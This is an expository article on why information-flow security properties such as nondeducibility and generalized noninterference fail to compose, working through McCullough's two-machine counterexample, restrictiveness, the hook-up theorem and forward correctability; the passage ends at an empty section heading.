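# Why secure components can form an insecure system: composition of information-flow properties

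## Security levels, traces and what it means to connect two systems

An information-flow property requires that outsiders cannot infer the secrets put into a computer system from what they can observe of it. Engineers can prove such a property for one system at a time. Composition means connecting several of these systems (the components) into a larger one (the composite), and the question is how much of what engineers proved about the components still holds for the composite.

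Designers hope that a system built from secure components will itself be secure. McLean (1994), in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets Closed Under Selective Interleaving Functions*, treats the ability to build dependable systems from specified components as a precondition for networks, for the use of off-the-shelf products and for any system assembled from verified parts. Brackin, Foley and colleagues (1996), in *Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment*, argue that small trusted components are easier to verify than one big system. But in the late 1980s the computer scientist Daryl McCullough showed that two systems can each keep their secrets when run alone and leak them when connected. How this can happen depends on what "keeping a secret" means, and the definitions came from military computing.

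### Levels, events and traces

A military office gives every document and employee a level, such as unclassified, confidential, secret or top secret, and employees may read only documents at or below their own level. Computers make this rule harder to enforce because a program can move information without anyone opening a document. The usual concern is a Trojan horse, a program that does useful work for a cleared user while secretly passing what it reads to an accomplice.

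The older Bell-LaPadula model counters this threat by letting a process read only from its own level or below and write only to its own level or above. A process such as a file server, which has to read and write files at every level, can't follow these rules, so the model exempts it as a "trusted process". Brackin and colleagues point out that the model has no standard rules for how a trusted process should behave. Information-flow properties address this by constraining how a system's outputs relate to its inputs, whatever happens inside.

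Nearly everything here can be stated with two security levels. High events are secret, and low events are the ones an untrusted observer can see. An event is a single input, output or internal action, and a trace is a finite sequence of events that the system can produce. *A General Theory of Security Properties* (Zakinthinos and Lee, 1997) describes a system without reference to code or memory, using only four sets: its events *E*, its inputs *I*, its outputs *O* and its traces *T*.

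For a small example, imagine an automated mail counter. Its events are:

- *packet*, a high input: a cleared user hands in a sealed packet
- *receipt*, a high output: the counter acknowledges a packet
- *letter*, a low input: anyone at all hands in an ordinary letter
- *green* and *red*, low outputs: a lamp on the public side flashes in that colour

The counter issues one receipt for each packet, some time after the packet arrives. The lamp flashes only when the counter has issued a receipt for every packet received so far. Otherwise, the inputs do not determine when the lamp flashes or in which colour. So ⟨packet, receipt, green⟩ and ⟨packet, receipt, red⟩ are both traces. ⟨packet, green⟩ is not a trace, because the lamp flashes before the counter has issued the receipt.

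The counter is nondeterministic because the same inputs can lead to different outputs. Most real systems are also nondeterministic. UC Davis' computer security lecture *Lecture 12, April 24* (2026) drops the assumption of determinism because real systems are full of asynchronous events.

The counter also takes packets and letters at any moment. If τ is a trace and *e* is an input, then τ followed by *e* is also a trace. This property is called input totality, and much of the literature assumes it. Brackin and colleagues explain that if a machine sometimes refuses an input, a user whose input is accepted learns something about the machine's state. Under input totality, information enters only through inputs and leaves only through outputs. They regard the assumption as a technical simplification and don't claim that machines without it are insecure. Zakinthinos and Lee give a second reason,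 that without input totality one component might send an output its neighbour cannot accept, and the connection would make no sense. McLean does not assume input totality and instead requires every connection to meet an extra compatibility condition.

### Noninterference

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, gave the definition from which the others descend. Their system is a deterministic state machine: the sequence of commands fixes the state, and the state fixes what each user sees. Let *w* be any sequence of commands, each tagged with the user who gave it, and let purge(*w*) be the same sequence without the high users' commands. Write out(*u*, *w*) for what user *u* sees after *w*. The machine satisfies noninterference if, for every *w* and every low user *u*,

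out(*u*, *w*) = out(*u*, purge(*w*)).

High inputs, in other words, make no difference to what the low observer sees. (Goguen and Meseguer state the condition for any two groups of users and any set of commands. High and low users are a special case.)

The UC Davis lecture illustrates this with a machine that stores one high bit and one low bit, initially 0 and 1. A cleared user, Heidi, and an uncleared user, Lucy, can each give a command that flips both bits or one that leaves both alone, and Lucy sees the low bit after every command. If Heidi leaves the bits alone, Lucy flips them and Heidi flips them again, Lucy sees 1, 0, 1. Without Heidi's two commands she would have seen a single 0, so Heidi interferes. If each user's commands instead affect only the bit at that user's level, and each output goes only to that level, Lucy sees a single 0 whether Heidi acts or not, and noninterference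 holds.

The definition does not apply to the mail counter, because purging compares the single output of one input sequence with the single output of another, and the counter has several possible outputs for each.

### Nondeducibility

David Sutherland proposed a more general idea, nondeducibility (also called deducibility security), in 1986. Purdue University's *Nondeducibility, Confinement & Covert Channels* presents each possible execution of the system as a possible world, and an observer who knows nothing can't tell which world is the actual one. Secrecy means that a low observation does not shrink the range of possible secrets. In *A Comparison of Semantic Models for Noninterference*, van der Meyden and Zhang (2008) state the usual version, which requires that for every sequence of high inputs and every view the low user could have, some run of the system contains both, so the low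 user can never rule out any sequence of high inputs.

In 1990 McLean objected in *Security Models and Information Flow* that the definition of nondeducibility is symmetric. It requires that whenever a high input sequence *H* and a low observation *L* each have nonzero probability, *H* also has nonzero probability given *L*, and this condition stays the same if *H* and *L* are swapped. Nondeducibility therefore cannot distinguish a forbidden flow from high to low from a permitted flow from low to high. In McLean's example, a low user types a number, the system shows it to a cleared user, and the cleared user must reply with a different one. The low user can rule out one high input, so nondeducibility fails, although the only real flow is from low to high. Requiring input totality excludes this example, because an input-total machine would have to accept the forbidden number as well. McLean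 replies that a theory of secrecy shouldn't impose that restriction.

A different weakness appears in the mail counter if its designer adds a rule that the lamp may flash green only if no packet has arrived so far. It may still flash red at any time. The new counter satisfies nondeducibility, which requires only that the high inputs fit somewhere in the trace. Any number of packets is consistent with what the lamp shows, since they could all arrive after the last flash. But a low observer who sees green learns that no packet has arrived yet, which is information about the high inputs.

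### Generalized noninterference

Generalized noninterference (GNI) closes that gap. The literature traces it to two papers, one of which is McCullough's *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (1988). If high inputs are inserted or deleted at any point in a trace, a change called a perturbation, the result may no longer be a trace. GNI requires that some further change, called a correction, turns it back into one by altering only high outputs, so the low events stay the same.

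The original mail counter has the trace ⟨packet, receipt, green⟩. Deleting the packet leaves ⟨receipt, green⟩, which is impossible because the counter never acknowledges a packet it didn't get. Deleting the receipt as well gives ⟨green⟩, which is a trace. The opposite perturbation inserts a second packet just before the flash. The result, ⟨packet, receipt, packet, green⟩, is also impossible because a receipt is due. Inserting that receipt repairs the sequence, giving ⟨packet, receipt, packet, receipt, green⟩. The low observer sees one green flash in every version.

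These two repairs work for every trace of the counter. When we insert a packet, we add a receipt immediately after it, and when we delete a packet, we remove the next receipt, if any. The original counter therefore satisfies GNI. The version with the extra rule violates it, because if we insert a packet before the flash in ⟨green⟩, adding or removing receipts cannot make green possible again.

The traces of the second counter are all traces of the first, so the designer created a leak just by removing behaviour. Removing behaviour can't violate an ordinary requirement, such as that every receipt follows a packet, because such a requirement holds or fails for each trace separately. McLean concludes that GNI and its relatives are properties of sets of traces, since they require certain alternative traces to exist. An established theory of composition by Martín Abadi and Leslie Lamport covers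 only ordinary requirements, so it does not apply directly here.

GNI and nondeducibility are also possibilistic, meaning that they depend only on which traces can occur, not on how often they occur. If the original counter's lamp flashed green 99 times in 100 before the first packet and once in 100 afterwards, its set of traces would be the same and it would still satisfy GNI. But an observer who watched several flashes could probably infer whether a packet had arrived.

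Like noninterference, they also protect only high inputs, so they work only where secrets enter the system from outside. McLean gives the example of a system that turns a low-level seed into a secret cryptographic key. Adding a public channel that repeats the key would not violate noninterference, because there is no high input for the channel to reveal.

The name GNI is used for two different properties. McCullough's version allows corrections only after the point of the perturbation. McLean drops that condition, as do Zakinthinos and Lee. Their version requires that, however the low events of any trace are interleaved with any sequence of high inputs, some trace has exactly those low events and high inputs in that order. The high outputs can be anything.

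Another machine with packets and a lamp shows the difference. It may issue a high output called *flag*, but only as its first event, and its lamp flashes once, green if the total number of flags and packets so far is even and red if it is odd. Inserting a packet into ⟨green⟩ makes the total odd, and the only repair is ⟨flag, packet, green⟩, where the correction comes *before* the packet. The machine therefore passes the weaker test but fails McCullough's. This matters because a cleared accomplice who knows whether the flag was issued can choose the lamp's colour by submitting or withholding a packet. Both papers adopt the weaker version because it is simpler to present, and both state that their results don't depend on the choice.

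### Connecting two systems

Suppose an engineer now feeds the counter's receipts into a second component, a ledger. The ledger has one input, *receipt*, and one high output, *entry*, which it produces once for each receipt. What are the traces of the composite?

Zakinthinos and Lee answer with projections. Write α↾*E*₁ for the sequence α with every event outside *E*₁ removed. If the components have event sets *E*₁ and *E*₂ and trace sets *T*₁ and *T*₂, the traces of the composite are

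*T* = { α ∈ (*E*₁ ∪ *E*₂)\* : α↾*E*₁ ∈ *T*₁ and α↾*E*₂ ∈ *T*₂ }.

So a sequence is a trace of the composite exactly when each component's own events, taken in order, form a trace of that component. The sequence ⟨packet, receipt, entry, green⟩ is a trace of the composite because ⟨packet, receipt, green⟩ is a trace of the counter and ⟨receipt, entry⟩ is a trace of the ledger. The sequence ⟨packet, entry, receipt⟩ is not, because the ledger cannot record a receipt before it arrives.

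The components may share an event only if it is an output of one and an input of the other. Such an event becomes internal to the composite, as *receipt* does here, and the remaining inputs and outputs connect the composite to its environment. Brackin and colleagues use the same notion of connection, which they take from CSP, Tony Hoare's formal language for communicating processes. They state the assumption behind it, that the shared events are the only link between the two components. If the counter and the ledger also competed for one processor, the model would not include that influence.

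A property is composable under a given kind of connection if the composite system has it whenever all the components do. The most general kind is the hook-up, in which each component can exchange events with the other and with the outside. GNI is not composable under hook-up, so McCullough replaced it with a stronger property, restrictiveness. Composability therefore depends largely on how the components are connected, and McLean distinguishes three cases.

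In the simplest form of composition, the two systems run side by side and exchange nothing. The composite system has the inputs and outputs of both.

In a one-way connection, such as the one between the counter and the ledger, outputs of one system become inputs of the other and nothing flows back. McLean's basic definition sends *all* of the first system's outputs into the second. To let both systems also communicate with the outside, he adds channels that copy their input to their output. He calls this kind of connection a "cascade", a term that has a different meaning in network security.

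The last kind of connection is feedback. McLean describes one system as a front end and the other as a back end. The user sends an input to the front end, which passes something on to the back end. The back end's answer returns to the front end as a new input before the user gets a reply. The front end's inputs therefore alternate between the user and the back end. The mail counter would be a front end of this kind if the ledger sent back a serial number that the counter had to print on each receipt before releasing it. What the counter passed to the ledger could then affect what the counter received next.

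## McCullough's example: two secure systems that leak when connected

McCullough's counterexample joins two small machines, A and B, in a feedback connection. Each machine satisfies nondeducibility and GNI on its own. Once they are connected, an untrusted observer who compares their low outputs learns whether the number of secret inputs was odd or even.

### The two machines

Brackin and colleagues describe A as a machine with one channel on its left and one on its right. A first receives and sends high events, in any number and any order. Its high outputs leave on the right, and it may send one at any moment. At some point A sends the low output *stop* on the right, and then a low report on the left. This report is *odd* if the total number of high inputs and outputs before *stop* was odd, and *even* if it was even.

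B works in the same way, except that its high outputs leave on the left and its report leaves on the right. More importantly, *stop* is an input for B, so B does not control when the counting ends.

Some names for the high events make the traces easier to read:

- *secret*, a high input that reaches A from outside
- *ping*, a high output of A, which B will receive once the machines are connected
- *pong*, a high output of B, which A will receive

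A can send pings without having received anything, and B can send pongs the same way, so a pong is not an answer to a ping, despite the names. *A-odd* and *A-even* are A's two possible reports, and *B-odd* and *B-even* are B's.

Consider A alone, with *secret* and *pong* as its high inputs and *ping* as its high output. One of its traces is ⟨stop, A-even⟩, in which nothing high happens. To test GNI, we insert a secret before *stop*. The result, ⟨secret, stop, A-even⟩, is impossible, because A has counted one high event and would have to report *odd*. One extra ping brings the count to two and gives a trace again:

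⟨secret, ping, stop, A-even⟩.

Deletion works the same way. Deleting the secret from ⟨secret, stop, A-odd⟩ gives the impossible sequence ⟨stop, A-odd⟩, and adding a ping turns this into the trace ⟨ping, stop, A-odd⟩. A change after *stop* needs no repair, since A has finished counting. Because the extra ping can go exactly where the secret was inserted or deleted, A satisfies both McCullough's stricter version of GNI and the weaker one.

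For B, *ping* is the high input and *pong* the high output. Inserting a ping into ⟨stop, B-even⟩ gives ⟨ping, stop, B-even⟩, which is impossible, and one extra pong repairs it:

⟨ping, pong, stop, B-even⟩.

So B satisfies GNI too. (It fails restrictiveness, McCullough's stronger property, because a ping immediately followed by *stop* does not have the same effect on B as *stop* alone.)

Both machines also satisfy nondeducibility. Whatever high inputs A receives, it can report either *odd* or *even*, depending on how many pings it sends. The same is true of B and its pongs, so neither machine's report rules out any sequence of high inputs.

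### What happens when they are connected

Suppose an engineer connects A's right channel to B's left channel. Pings, pongs and *stop* become internal to the composite. Secrets still enter A from outside, and low observers still see the two reports. As before, each machine's own events must form one of its traces.

We can start from the trace ⟨stop, A-even, B-even⟩ and again insert a secret before *stop*. This makes A's report wrong, and we can try to correct it with a ping:

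⟨secret, ping, stop, A-even, B-even⟩.

A's count is now two, as it should be, but B has received one ping and would have to report *odd*. B's usual repair is a pong:

⟨secret, ping, pong, stop, A-even, B-even⟩.

This brings B's count to two but A's to three. Another ping would correct A and make B wrong again, and so on without end.

No cleverer repair exists, as a count of the events shows. Suppose that *s* secrets come before *stop*, along with *n* pings and pongs in total. B counts *n* high events and A counts *s* + *n*. The counts differ by *s*, whatever *n* is, so the reports match exactly when *s* is even.

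| Secrets before *stop* | A's count | B's count | Possible reports (A and B) | Do the reports match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | *n* | *n* | even and even, or odd and odd | yes |
| 1 | *n* + 1 | *n* | odd and even, or even and odd | no |
| 2 | *n* + 2 | *n* | even and even, or odd and odd | yes |
| 3 | *n* + 3 | *n* | odd and even, or even and odd | no |

An observer who sees only one report still learns nothing, since each machine can report *odd* or *even* in every row. Seeing both reports reveals one bit, whether *s* is odd. The result is the same if B also accepts secrets from outside and *s* is the total for both machines.

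UC Davis' *Lecture 13, April 27* (2026) presents the same example for GNI, with machines called "cat" and "dog" that output 0 or 1. Its slides conclude that equal outputs mean no high input has arrived from outside. This is too strong, because two high inputs also produce equal outputs.

The composite violates GNI and nondeducibility in slightly different ways. Inserting a single secret before *stop* is enough to violate GNI. Nondeducibility ignores where secrets occur in the trace, and they can also arrive after *stop*, when neither machine is counting. Matching reports are therefore consistent with any number of secrets. Differing reports rule out only the possibility that there were no secrets, but that is enough to violate nondeducibility. Brackin and colleagues draw this inference from the example.

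### Why the repairs stop working

When A runs alone, a ping has no further effect on what the observer sees once it leaves the machine, so A can always use one to hide a secret.

In the composite, the ping is an input to B, and B's public report depends on it. B could offset the ping with a pong, but the pong is an input to A. The secret is the only event that just one machine counts. Both machines count every ping and pong, so each one changes both reports at once and can't hide a difference between them.

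Any other high event that only one machine counted would hide the secret again. Suppose the engineer cuts the return line, so pongs go to a cleared user instead of A. Then ⟨secret, ping, pong, stop, A-even, B-even⟩ is a possible trace, because A counts the secret and the ping while B counts the ping and the pong. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that connecting systems without feedback always preserves noninterference.

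A slow return line could also hide whether there was a secret. If a pong is still on its way when A issues *stop*, B has counted it and A has not, so the reports can differ without any secret. UC Davis excludes this case by assuming that every message arrives once it is sent. Even without that assumption, the protection would only be possibilistic. If late pongs were rare, an observer who saw two different reports could still conclude that there had probably been a secret.

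This counterexample shows that proving nondeducibility or GNI for each component is not enough to establish it for the composite. The proofs for A and B are correct, and both machines behave as they did before. The connection changes only what happens to their high outputs. The machines are artificial, however, and the example doesn't show that most connections leak.

### The example as addition modulo 2

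We can restate the example in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. This version is not in McCullough's text, but it makes probabilities easy to add. Let *s* now be 1 if the number of secrets before *stop* is odd and 0 if it is even. Define *r* the same way for pings and *q* for pongs.

- A publishes *x* = *s* + *q* + *r* and sends *r* to B.
- B publishes *y* = *r* + *q* and sends *q* to A.

An observer who adds the two published values gets

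*x* + *y* = *s* + 2*q* + 2*r* = *s*,

because anything added to itself is 0 modulo 2.

Now suppose that A chooses *r* by tossing a fair coin and B independently chooses *q* by tossing another. For A alone, with the high inputs *s* and *q* fixed in advance, *x* equals *s* + *q* if *r* = 0 and the opposite value if *r* = 1. Each case has probability 1/2, so *x* is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the high inputs are. The same argument applies to *y*, with *r* fixed and *q* chosen by coin toss. An observer could watch either machine through any number of runs without gaining even statistical evidence about its high inputs.

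In the composite, *x* and *y* are each still equally likely to be 0 or 1, but together they determine the secret. If *s* = 0, the observer sees (0, 0) half the time and (1, 1) half the time. If *s* = 1, the observer sees (0, 1) or (1, 0).

Information theory gives a measure of the leak. Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, define the information that passes through a channel as

*I*(*X*; *Y*) = *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X* | *Y*),

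where *H*(*X*) is the receiver's uncertainty about the input *X*, in bits, and *H*(*X* | *Y*) is the uncertainty that remains after the receiver sees the output *Y*. If *s* is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the initial uncertainty is one bit. Seeing *x* alone leaves all of it, and so does seeing *y* alone, so each output by itself leaks zero bits. Seeing both leaves no uncertainty, so together they leak one bit.

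Probabilistic definitions can therefore have the same problem as possibilistic ones such as GNI. A probabilistic definition that tests each machine against high inputs fixed in advance accepts both A and B, but the composite still leaks. The coin *r* hides *s* + *q* only as long as the observer can't find out *r*. B receives *r* and publishes *r* + *q*, which the observer can add to *x* to recover *s*.

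The condition "fixed in advance" matters because, if A sends *r* before it receives *q*, a cleared accomplice connected to A can wait for *r* and then choose *q* = *r*. Then *q* and *r* cancel, and A publishes *x* = *s*. Under a stricter definition that covered such accomplices, A would count as insecure even when it runs alone.

### The papers of 1987 and 1988

The usual account credits two of McCullough's papers with the discovery. McCullough showed in *Specifications for Multi-Level Security and a Hook-Up Property* (1987) that nondeducibility can fail when secure systems are connected, and in a 1988 paper that the same is true of GNI. The second result was needed because GNI is stricter than nondeducibility, and a stricter definition might have been composable.

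McLean (1996), in *A general theory of composition for a class of "possibilistic" properties*, also traces research on the problem to McCullough's 1987 paper. That paper already proposed a remedy. According to Brackin and colleagues, it defined a property similar to restrictiveness using only traces, whereas their own definition of restrictiveness uses machine states.

Their 1996 report, which McCullough co-wrote, reprints material from his *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (1990). The report presents A and B as a counterexample for nondeducibility, while UC Davis uses the same pair for GNI, and both accounts are correct.

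### Does one bit matter?

The composite leaks a single bit, and only to someone who sees both reports, so one could argue that the leak is harmless. Jonathan Millen, a computer security researcher who worked for many years at the MITRE Corporation, made a similar point in an interview with Luke Muehlhauser. He said that under definitions based on noninterference, even a fraction of a bit is too much, but that we really want to know whether an attacker can set up a recurrent channel that yields a large or unbounded amount of information.

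The US Defense Department also tolerated small leaks. A covert channel is a way of passing information that violates a system's security policy. The department's evaluation standard, known as the Orange Book, described covert channels slower than one bit per second as "acceptable in most application environments" (discussed in Proctor and Neumann, 1992, *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*).

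But A and B can form a recurrent channel if they run more than once. Suppose both machines reset their counts after each pair of reports. A Trojan horse on the high side can send one secret in a round to signal 1 and none to signal 0. Its accomplice compares the two reports to read the bit. The pings and pongs cancel out, so every bit arrives correctly. If the machines complete a thousand rounds per second, the channel's rate is a thousand times the Orange Book's threshold.

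Even a very slow channel can do damage if the secret is short. Proctor and Neumann doubt that many security officers care only about how quickly their data leaks. They describe a channel that carries one bit about every seventeen minutes and gets a quarter of its bits wrong. A spy who wants the answer to one yes-or-no question can have a Trojan horse send it repeatedly and be 99 percent sure of the answer after about five hours. They accept some exceptions, such as tactical information that will no longer be secret by the time it gets out.

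Moskowitz and Kang give a more extreme case. The first bit sent through their channel takes one unit of time, and each later bit takes twice as long as the one before. The channel's capacity, which is its best possible rate over the long run, is zero, but a four-bit message gets through without error in 15 units of time. They therefore propose supplementing capacity with a "small message criterion" that would specify how much covert transmission a system may allow when the message is short.

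Brackin and colleagues also write that it is not difficult to combine several slightly leaky systems into a very leaky one. They do not give a scheme for this and refer instead to McCullough's *Covert Channels and Degrees of Insecurity* (1988).

Suppose an archive releases a large secret file to anyone who enters the right 20-digit code and locks permanently after one wrong attempt. If the code is random, an outsider who guesses has one chance in 10²⁰ of getting the file, so the archive on its own leaks almost nothing on average. The archive sends a copy of the code to a backup system, which has a flaw that reveals only the code, a leak of about 66 bits. An outsider with access to both systems can read the code from the backup, enter it into the archive and get the whole file, which could be billions of times larger than the code. Like the coin *r* in the earlier example, the code is a value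 that one component's security depends on and another component reveals.

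## Restrictiveness and forward correctability: properties that survive any connection

McCullough traced the failure to how machine B handles *stop*. B hides a ping by sending a pong, but it cannot do so if *stop* immediately follows the ping, and GNI permits this.

Brackin and colleagues describe the missing requirement in terms of a system's "low-level state", the facts about its past that affect its future low behaviour. A high input should leave this state unchanged, so that the system responds to the next low input in the same way whether or not a high input came just before it. Restrictiveness is a formal definition of this requirement.

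### Restrictiveness

A state machine has a set of states, an initial state, a set of events and a set of transitions. The notation *s* –*e*→ *s*′ means that event *e* can take the machine from state *s* to state *s*′, and the same notation applies to sequences of events. A nondeterministic machine may have several transitions for the same event.

The definition also needs a relation, written ≈, that says what looks the same to the low observer. Two states are equivalent if they differ only in high information. Two sequences are equivalent if they contain the same low events in the same order, so ⟨ping, stop⟩ ≈ ⟨stop⟩. A machine is restrictive if it meets three conditions:

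1. Input totality: the machine accepts every input in every state.
2. The input condition: if *s* –β→ *s*′, *t* ≈ *s*, and β and γ are equivalent sequences of inputs, then *t* –γ→ *t*′ for some state *t*′ ≈ *s*′.
3. The output condition: if *s* –β→ *s*′ for a sequence of outputs β, and *t* ≈ *s*, then *t* –γ→ *t*′ for some sequence of outputs γ ≈ β and some state *t*′ ≈ *s*′.

In other words, equivalent states respond equivalently to equivalent inputs, and they can produce equivalent outputs and still be equivalent afterwards. Under the output condition, the machine may add or leave out high outputs to make γ match β, but under the input condition it must take γ exactly as given, with no outputs in between. If β is a single ping and γ is empty, the input condition means that a ping leaves the machine in a state equivalent to its previous one.

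The person doing the proof has to find a suitable relation on states. Van der Meyden and Zhang therefore call a machine restrictive if such a relation exists, and they call it an unwinding relation. No relation works for B, as we can see in three steps:

1. Let *s* be B's initial state and *t* its state after one ping. The input condition requires *t* ≈ *s*.
2. Suppose *stop* arrives in each of these states and leads to *s*′ and *t*′. The input condition now requires *t*′ ≈ *s*′.
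3. From *s*′, B can report *B-even*. The output condition requires B to be able to report *B-even* from *t*′ as well, perhaps with some extra pongs. But B's count stopped at one, so it can only report *B-odd*.

To satisfy the output condition, we could use a relation that separates odd counts from even ones, but then the ping would violate the input condition.

Machine A, however, is restrictive. Because *stop* is an output of A, A can always send a ping before it. We can treat all of A's states before *stop* as equivalent and divide the states after it by whether A will report *odd* or *even*. If a secret has made the count odd, A can match the output ⟨stop⟩ with ⟨ping, stop⟩, after which it will report *even*, as the output condition requires.

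A small change to B gives a restrictive machine, C. C behaves like B but keeps counting until it sends its own report, *C-odd* or *C-even*. After ⟨ping, stop⟩, C can still send a pong and then report *C-even*.

Input totality excludes systems such as a mailbox that rejects messages when full, or a program that ignores everything else while it waits for a reply. Mantel (2002), in *On the Composition of Secure Systems*, calls the assumption "quite restrictive" and does without it in his general model. Brackin and colleagues also give a later version of the definition that drops the separate requirement of input totality and keeps the other two conditions. A machine can then refuse inputs at the lowest level, but only if it would refuse them in every equivalent state, so the low user learns nothing about high inputs from a refusal. The machine must still accept all high inputs.

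### The hook-up theorem

By the hook-up theorem, any system formed by hooking up two restrictive machines is also restrictive, even with feedback.

To prove it, call the machines M and N. A state of the composite is a pair (*s*, *u*), with *s* a state of M and *u* a state of N. Two pairs are equivalent if their M parts are equivalent and their N parts are equivalent. Events that M and N exchange become internal to the composite, and the proof treats them as outputs.

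Input totality carries over to the composite because each machine accepts its share of any sequence of outside inputs. The input condition also carries over. If two input sequences are equivalent for the composite, M's shares of them are equivalent and N's are too, so each machine reaches equivalent states after the two sequences.

Feedback matters only for the output condition. Suppose that (*s*, *u*) ≈ (*t*, *v*) and that the composite moves from (*s*, *u*) to (*s*′, *u*′) by producing a single output *e*. We can repeat the argument for longer sequences. Suppose also that *e* comes from M, since the argument for N is the same with the roles exchanged.

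1. M is restrictive, so from *t* it can produce a sequence of outputs γ ≈ ⟨*e*⟩ and reach a state *t*′ ≈ *s*′.
2. Some events in γ may go to N. Because γ contains only outputs of M, N receives all of these events as inputs.
3. γ and ⟨*e*⟩ contain the same low events. N's share of γ is therefore equivalent to N's share of ⟨*e*⟩.
4. By the input condition, N can take its share of γ from state *v* and reach a state *v*′ ≈ *u*′.
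5. The composite can therefore produce γ from (*t*, *v*) and reach (*t*′, *v*′) ≈ (*s*′, *u*′).

In steps 2 to 4, an output of one machine becomes an input of the other, the point at which the repairs to A and B failed. M may have added high outputs to γ to hide a secret, and N receives these as unexpected high inputs. Under GNI, N might have to send a repair of its own before the next low input, and that repair would disturb M. The input condition makes this unnecessary because N reaches an equivalent state without sending anything.

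We can watch this happen by connecting A to C instead of B. Start from the trace ⟨stop, A-even, C-even⟩ and insert a secret before *stop*. A's count is now odd, so A matches *stop* with ⟨ping, stop⟩. C takes both events as inputs and sends nothing yet. A reports *A-even*. C has counted one ping, so it matches its own report with ⟨pong, C-even⟩. The pong is an input to A, but A has finished counting and the pong has no effect on its report. The result is a trace:

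⟨secret, ping, stop, A-even, pong, C-even⟩.

Both reports are the same as before, and the secret is hidden. If B replaces C, the argument fails at step 4 because B's state after ⟨ping, stop⟩ is not equivalent to its state after ⟨stop⟩.

The composite is also a restrictive machine, so an engineer can connect it to other restrictive machines without having to prove separately that the whole system is restrictive.

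### Trojan horses in untrusted components

Nobody is likely to prove that every word processor and compiler on a computer is restrictive. Brackin and colleagues derive a rule for such untrusted processes from the hook-up theorem. Under this rule, each process has a security level and may receive inputs only at that level or lower and send outputs only at that level or higher.

A process that follows this rule is restrictive if it accepts the inputs that the rule permits and all the information in its state has the same level as the process. With two levels, a high process is restrictive because it never produces low outputs, so we can treat all its states as equivalent. A low process never receives high inputs, so it has no high information to reveal.

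A whole system is therefore restrictive if every component either follows this rule or has been proved restrictive. A Trojan horse in such a system is harmless as long as it can only send up and receive down. Proof effort can then go into the components that handle several levels at once, such as file servers. But something in the system still has to enforce the rule, and the conclusion holds only for what the model includes. Brackin and colleagues note that restrictiveness does not cover timing channels, so a Trojan horse could still signal by making other programs run faster or slower.

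### Why deterministic noninterference composes

For the deterministic machines that Goguen and Meseguer considered, noninterference and restrictiveness are the same property, and van der Meyden and Zhang prove that nondeducibility is equivalent to both.

To get from noninterference to restrictiveness, we call two states equivalent if the low user would see the same results from either one after any sequence of further commands. Under noninterference, deleting a high command never changes what the low user sees, so a high command always leads to an equivalent state. Applying the same low command to two equivalent states also gives equivalent states. If some later commands let the low user distinguish the new states, the low command followed by those commands would have distinguished the original ones. This relation is therefore an unwinding relation.

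Conversely, a deterministic machine that is restrictive also satisfies noninterference. The proof uses nondeducibility, which every restrictive machine satisfies. For any command sequence *w*, nondeducibility guarantees a run with no high commands that gives the low user the same view. Because the machine is deterministic, the only run with the same low commands and no high ones is the run for purge(*w*). The low user therefore sees the same thing after *w* and after purge(*w*), as noninterference requires.

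The hook-up theorem therefore applies to deterministic components that satisfy noninterference. Their composite is restrictive, and if it is also deterministic, it satisfies noninterference. Unlike A and B, such components cannot hide a high input behind a free choice of high outputs, because a deterministic machine satisfies noninterference only if high inputs never affect its low outputs.

A machine that can make choices may satisfy some of these properties but not others. Van der Meyden and Zhang describe a small machine that answers the low user's first command with 0 or 1 and repeats that answer forever. If a high command comes first, the answer is always 0. Like the mail counter with the extra rule, the machine satisfies nondeducibility because the high commands could all have come later. But it isn't restrictive, since a high command at the start rules out the answer 1.

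### Forward correctability

Johnson and Thayer (1988), in *Security and the Composition of Machines*, proposed another composable property, forward correctability, which we can state using traces alone. Mantel breaks it down into McCullough's stricter version of GNI, in which corrections come only after the perturbation, and two other conditions.

The further conditions cover high inputs that come directly before a low input. Let *c* be a high input, *l* a low input, and β and α sequences of events, with no high inputs in α.

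- If β *l* α is a trace, then β *c* *l* α′ is a trace for some α′.
- If β *c* *l* α is a trace, then β *l* α′ is a trace for some α′.

In both cases, α′ must have the same low events as α and no high inputs. GNI allows corrections between *c* and *l*, whereas forward correctability requires that the system can make all its corrections after *l*.

B fails this test because it has no trace that begins ⟨ping, stop⟩ and still contains *B-even*. Its usual repair, ⟨ping, pong, stop, B-even⟩, is enough for GNI but not for forward correctability. C has the trace ⟨ping, stop, pong, C-even⟩, so it passes. A has no low inputs, so it meets the extra conditions trivially.

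Forward correctability is composable under hook-up, for much the same reason as restrictiveness. Each low event is an output of at most one of the two machines. Only that machine may need to put repairs in front of the event. The other machine receives it as an input and can wait until afterwards to make its own repairs. A trace contains only finitely many low events, so the exchange of repairs comes to an end. (Johnson and Thayer's own proof used a "zipping lemma", which Mantel later generalized.)

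Every restrictive machine is also forward correctable. Suppose we insert a high input directly before a low one. The input condition guarantees that the machine is in an equivalent state both after the high input and after the low one. From there it can match the rest of the original trace event by event, adding or omitting high outputs where necessary. The same argument works for deletion.

A forward correctable machine need not be restrictive. Suppose a machine takes packets as high inputs and has a lamp that flashes twice, first white and then either green or red. If a packet arrives before the white flash, the machine picks the second colour during that flash. Otherwise it picks just before the second flash. Both colours are possible in either case, so packets don't change which sequences the lamp can show, and the machine is forward correctable.

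It isn't restrictive, however. Restrictiveness would require a machine that has already picked green to be equivalent, after the white flash, to one that hasn't picked yet, but only the undecided machine can still flash red. This difference cannot cause a leak in a composite, at least in terms of possible traces, because the composite's traces depend only on the traces of its components. Restrictiveness therefore rejects some harmless components.

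Forward correctability isn't the weakest composable property either, as Mantel shows by weakening it further. B also satisfies neither restrictiveness nor forward correctability, although it satisfies GNI when it runs alone. An evaluator who considers GNI sufficient for a finished system could accept B as one but would still have to reject it as a component. Brackin and colleagues make a similar distinction for nondeducibility, which they think may be a good definition for an entire system but not for its parts.

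The hook-up theorem can also fail to cover secure systems whose parts are insecure. Suppose one program copies secrets onto a public wire, and the wire's only reader is a program that discards whatever it receives. If no outsider can see the wire, nothing leaks. But the first program is not restrictive, so the theorem does not apply, and an engineer would have to prove directly that the combined system is secure.

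### Ulysses and Romulus

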